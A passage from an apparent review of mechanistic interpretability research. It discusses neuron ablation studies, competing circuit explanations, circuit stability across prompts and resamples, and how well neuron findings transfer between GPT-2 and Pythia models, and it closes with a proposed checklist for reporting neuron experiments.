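Yavuz also used the two-step questions to test whether a group of neurons is the only one that can produce an effect. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the question of who the main character is into the run on the full question. The intermediate answer's logit then rose above the right answer's in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying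 the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so the original group was one of several that would have worked.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and their effects add up. If the margin is 2, any five of them change the answer, and two separate sets of five are easy to find. If the margin is 4, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine share at least six neurons. Yavuz's results fit this account. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a margin of 4 or more, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

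More fundamentally, two incompatible explanations may both pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced its answers perfectly. These subnetworks had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to every neuron.

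They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same result as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

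These numbers don't transfer to GPT-2 Small. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer valid explanations, and a language model has to do far more tasks. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control what a model does. Competing explanations matter more when the aim is to say what a neuron is for. In that case, a label has to pass a test that rival labels fail.

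Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits that look different can work the same way. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. The model sees a series of random words in which one stretch repeats, and must give the word that followed that stretch the first time. The team tested four word-frequency bands and a mixed control condition, and ran the circuit search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

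Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches for words of the same frequency. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.39 between circuits for the same condition and 0.37 between circuits for different conditions. In functional tests, however, connections selected for only one condition also improved accuracy on the others, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

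The team also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six transformers whose rules relied on different components, the same tests detected the difference. Weak tests are therefore unlikely to explain why the team found no separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

Mahale calculated kappa using measures from Makou and colleagues' study and presents the result as an answer to it, but the two findings are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Makou and colleagues used one search method, with one threshold per model, and their circuits kept at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy in the four larger models. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that performed at chance. Good circuits from one method could all be versions of the same mechanism even if the full range of published settings produces contradictory descriptions.

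Both studies examined attention heads and whole MLP layers rather than single neurons. The closest parallel among neurons is a group of near-duplicates, where two analyses might select different members and still describe the same function. Their lists of neurons would seem to contradict each other, so it is better to ablate the neurons on each list and check whether the same predictions get worse.

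### New prompts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether the same units matter from one example of a task to the next. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the study scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. It then measured what share of each circuit's units appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. The ranges below cover two scoring methods, RelP and a form of integrated gradients.

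| | Heads and whole MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs (median) | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 1–5 points | 27–29 points |

The larger units recur, but they are much the same for every task. The neurons that recur are specific to their task, but they are only a small part of what the method selects for any one example.

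The 4% is far more than chance would produce. Ten percent of the neurons in the smallest of these models is about 23,000, so 4% of those is roughly 900. If the selections were random, essentially no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. On four of the six tasks, ablating the recurring neurons also did far more damage than ablating random sets of the same size. Much of the variation may reflect real differences between examples, because a science question about plants should involve different neurons from one about magnets.

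There were two exceptions. On the logic puzzles, ablating the recurring neurons did little more damage than ablating random ones. On the task with sentences like the one about Mary and John, ablating the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Mahale also used sentences of this kind, which may be a poor test for neurons because the model handles them mostly with attention heads.

The scoring method also affected which neurons were selected. For the same task and model, the two methods' selections had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16. A neuron's absence from a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter.

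Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of connections among heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small vary between prompts. When they patched each connection separately on each prompt, which avoids approximation error, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

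The average can still be accurate with variation of that size. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. A list of units selected by their averages is less stable, because many units score close to the cut-off and a small change in the sample moves some of them across it.

To measure this, the researchers drew 100 new samples from their prompts with replacement and repeated the whole search on each. Across GPT-2 Small, two Llama models and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with newly generated prompts, which is surprising because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 in at least 100 resamples. For a few named neurons, a confidence interval on each neuron's effect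 is more useful because it doesn't depend on the cutoff for including neurons in a list.

### Other models

A neuron's number doesn't identify a matching neuron in another model, and only about 4% of the neurons in a retrained GPT-2 Small closely match neurons in other retrained copies. A finding can therefore carry over only as a claim about a kind of neuron. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested one such claim, that some neurons help to represent who performed an action.

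They froze GPT-2 and trained a linear probe on its internal states to mark the words in a sentence that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" They then looked for neurons whose activations separated one role, such as the agent (who did it) or the time (when it happened), from the others. They set those neurons to zero and scored the probe again without retraining it. The table gives the change in the probe's F1 score on questions about that role, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

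| Model | Agent neurons | Random neurons, agent questions | Time neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 | not given |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 | not given |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |

The agent neurons clearly matter more than random ones in GPT-2 Small, but the effect nearly vanishes in GPT-2 Medium. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models spread the information over more neurons. The time neurons don't fit that explanation, because they matter more in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small. Size can't fully explain the agent result either, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small, yet its agent neurons have about a sixth of the effect.

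Griffiths and Musolesi also say that the effect reverses in larger models, so that removing agent neurons helps. The reversal occurred in the two larger of four small models they trained themselves, where ablation raised the score by 1.9 and 14.4 points. Those results come from single runs and a different procedure, in which they zeroed the neurons before training the whole model on the task. In GPT-2 and Pythia the effect shrinks to about zero, and the only positive value is well within the variation between seeds.

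The word "causal" may overstate what the experiment shows about GPT-2. The score measures what a trained reader can extract from the model's states, but GPT-2 might not use that information to predict the next token. OpenAI released only one training run of GPT-2 Small, so the five seeds can't show whether another run would have similar neurons. The comparison also used only zero ablation and unmatched random neurons.

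Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a model trained from another seed, or earlier in training. They cite a 2024 study of Pythia models, which found that a task's overall mechanism stays much the same across training and model size while the neurons involved keep changing. They conclude that a statement like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the model at the wrong level. But according to Makou and colleagues, that study compared attention heads, so it is indirect evidence about neurons.

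Their objection applies to claims about language models in general. A claim about neuron 11.2378 in OpenAI's weights can be true and useful even if no other model has a matching neuron, as long as nobody presents it as a claim about other models. The work on entropy neurons names six neurons in one model and also gives a procedure for finding neurons with the same properties in others.

### What a neuron report should state

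Many of these disagreements would be easier to resolve if papers gave enough detail for others to repeat the measurements. The table shows an example of the detail they could give, for an invented ablation of neuron 11.2378.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, with the repository and revision, run in 32-bit numbers |
| Weight preprocessing | LayerNorm's scale multiplied into the input weights; unembedding centred |
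| First token | Every text begins with the end-of-text marker; that position is neither ablated nor counted |
| Data | 2,000 C4 passages of 256 tokens, none of them used to choose the neuron |
| Firing rule | Activation after GELU above 0.1; negative activations don't count |
| Replacement value | Mean over 1,000 other passages, at every token; repeated with resampled values |
| Controls | 100 last-layer neurons with similar firing rates and output-weight lengths |
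| Result and uncertainty | Signed and absolute change in loss, with 95% intervals from resampling whole passages |

Some of these entries can change the result considerably, even though they look like formalities. "GPT-2 Small" can mean any of six sets of weights. Many studies select neurons by the lengths and angles of their weight vectors, which preprocessing changes. The first token often has extreme activations, so including it can shift a neuron's average, especially when the texts are short. Balogh's two papers give different firing rates for neuron 11.2123, and the sign in the firing rule accounts for most of the difference.

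The entry for uncertainty should also specify what varied. For Griffiths and Musolesi, "five seeds" meant training a reader five times, while in Mahale's study the seed only selected the prompts. Neither measures how much the result would differ in a retrained GPT-2. A report should also give the number of neurons and hypotheses the researcher tried before settling on the published ones.

Yavuz recommends three additions to studies that ablate a group of neurons together. The first is a control that takes replacement values from similar prompts, which revealed the problem with the capital-city neurons. The second is the range of subset sizes that are enough to produce the effect. The third is the intact model's margin, because a small margin makes almost any group look sufficient.

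Mahale also proposes that researchers list the settings they consider defensible, run them all, and report the share that supports the most common conclusion. In Mahale's study, that share was 41%. For a single neuron, three replacement values, two kinds of text and two measures of damage make 12 combinations. In layer 11, running all 12 would take little extra work.
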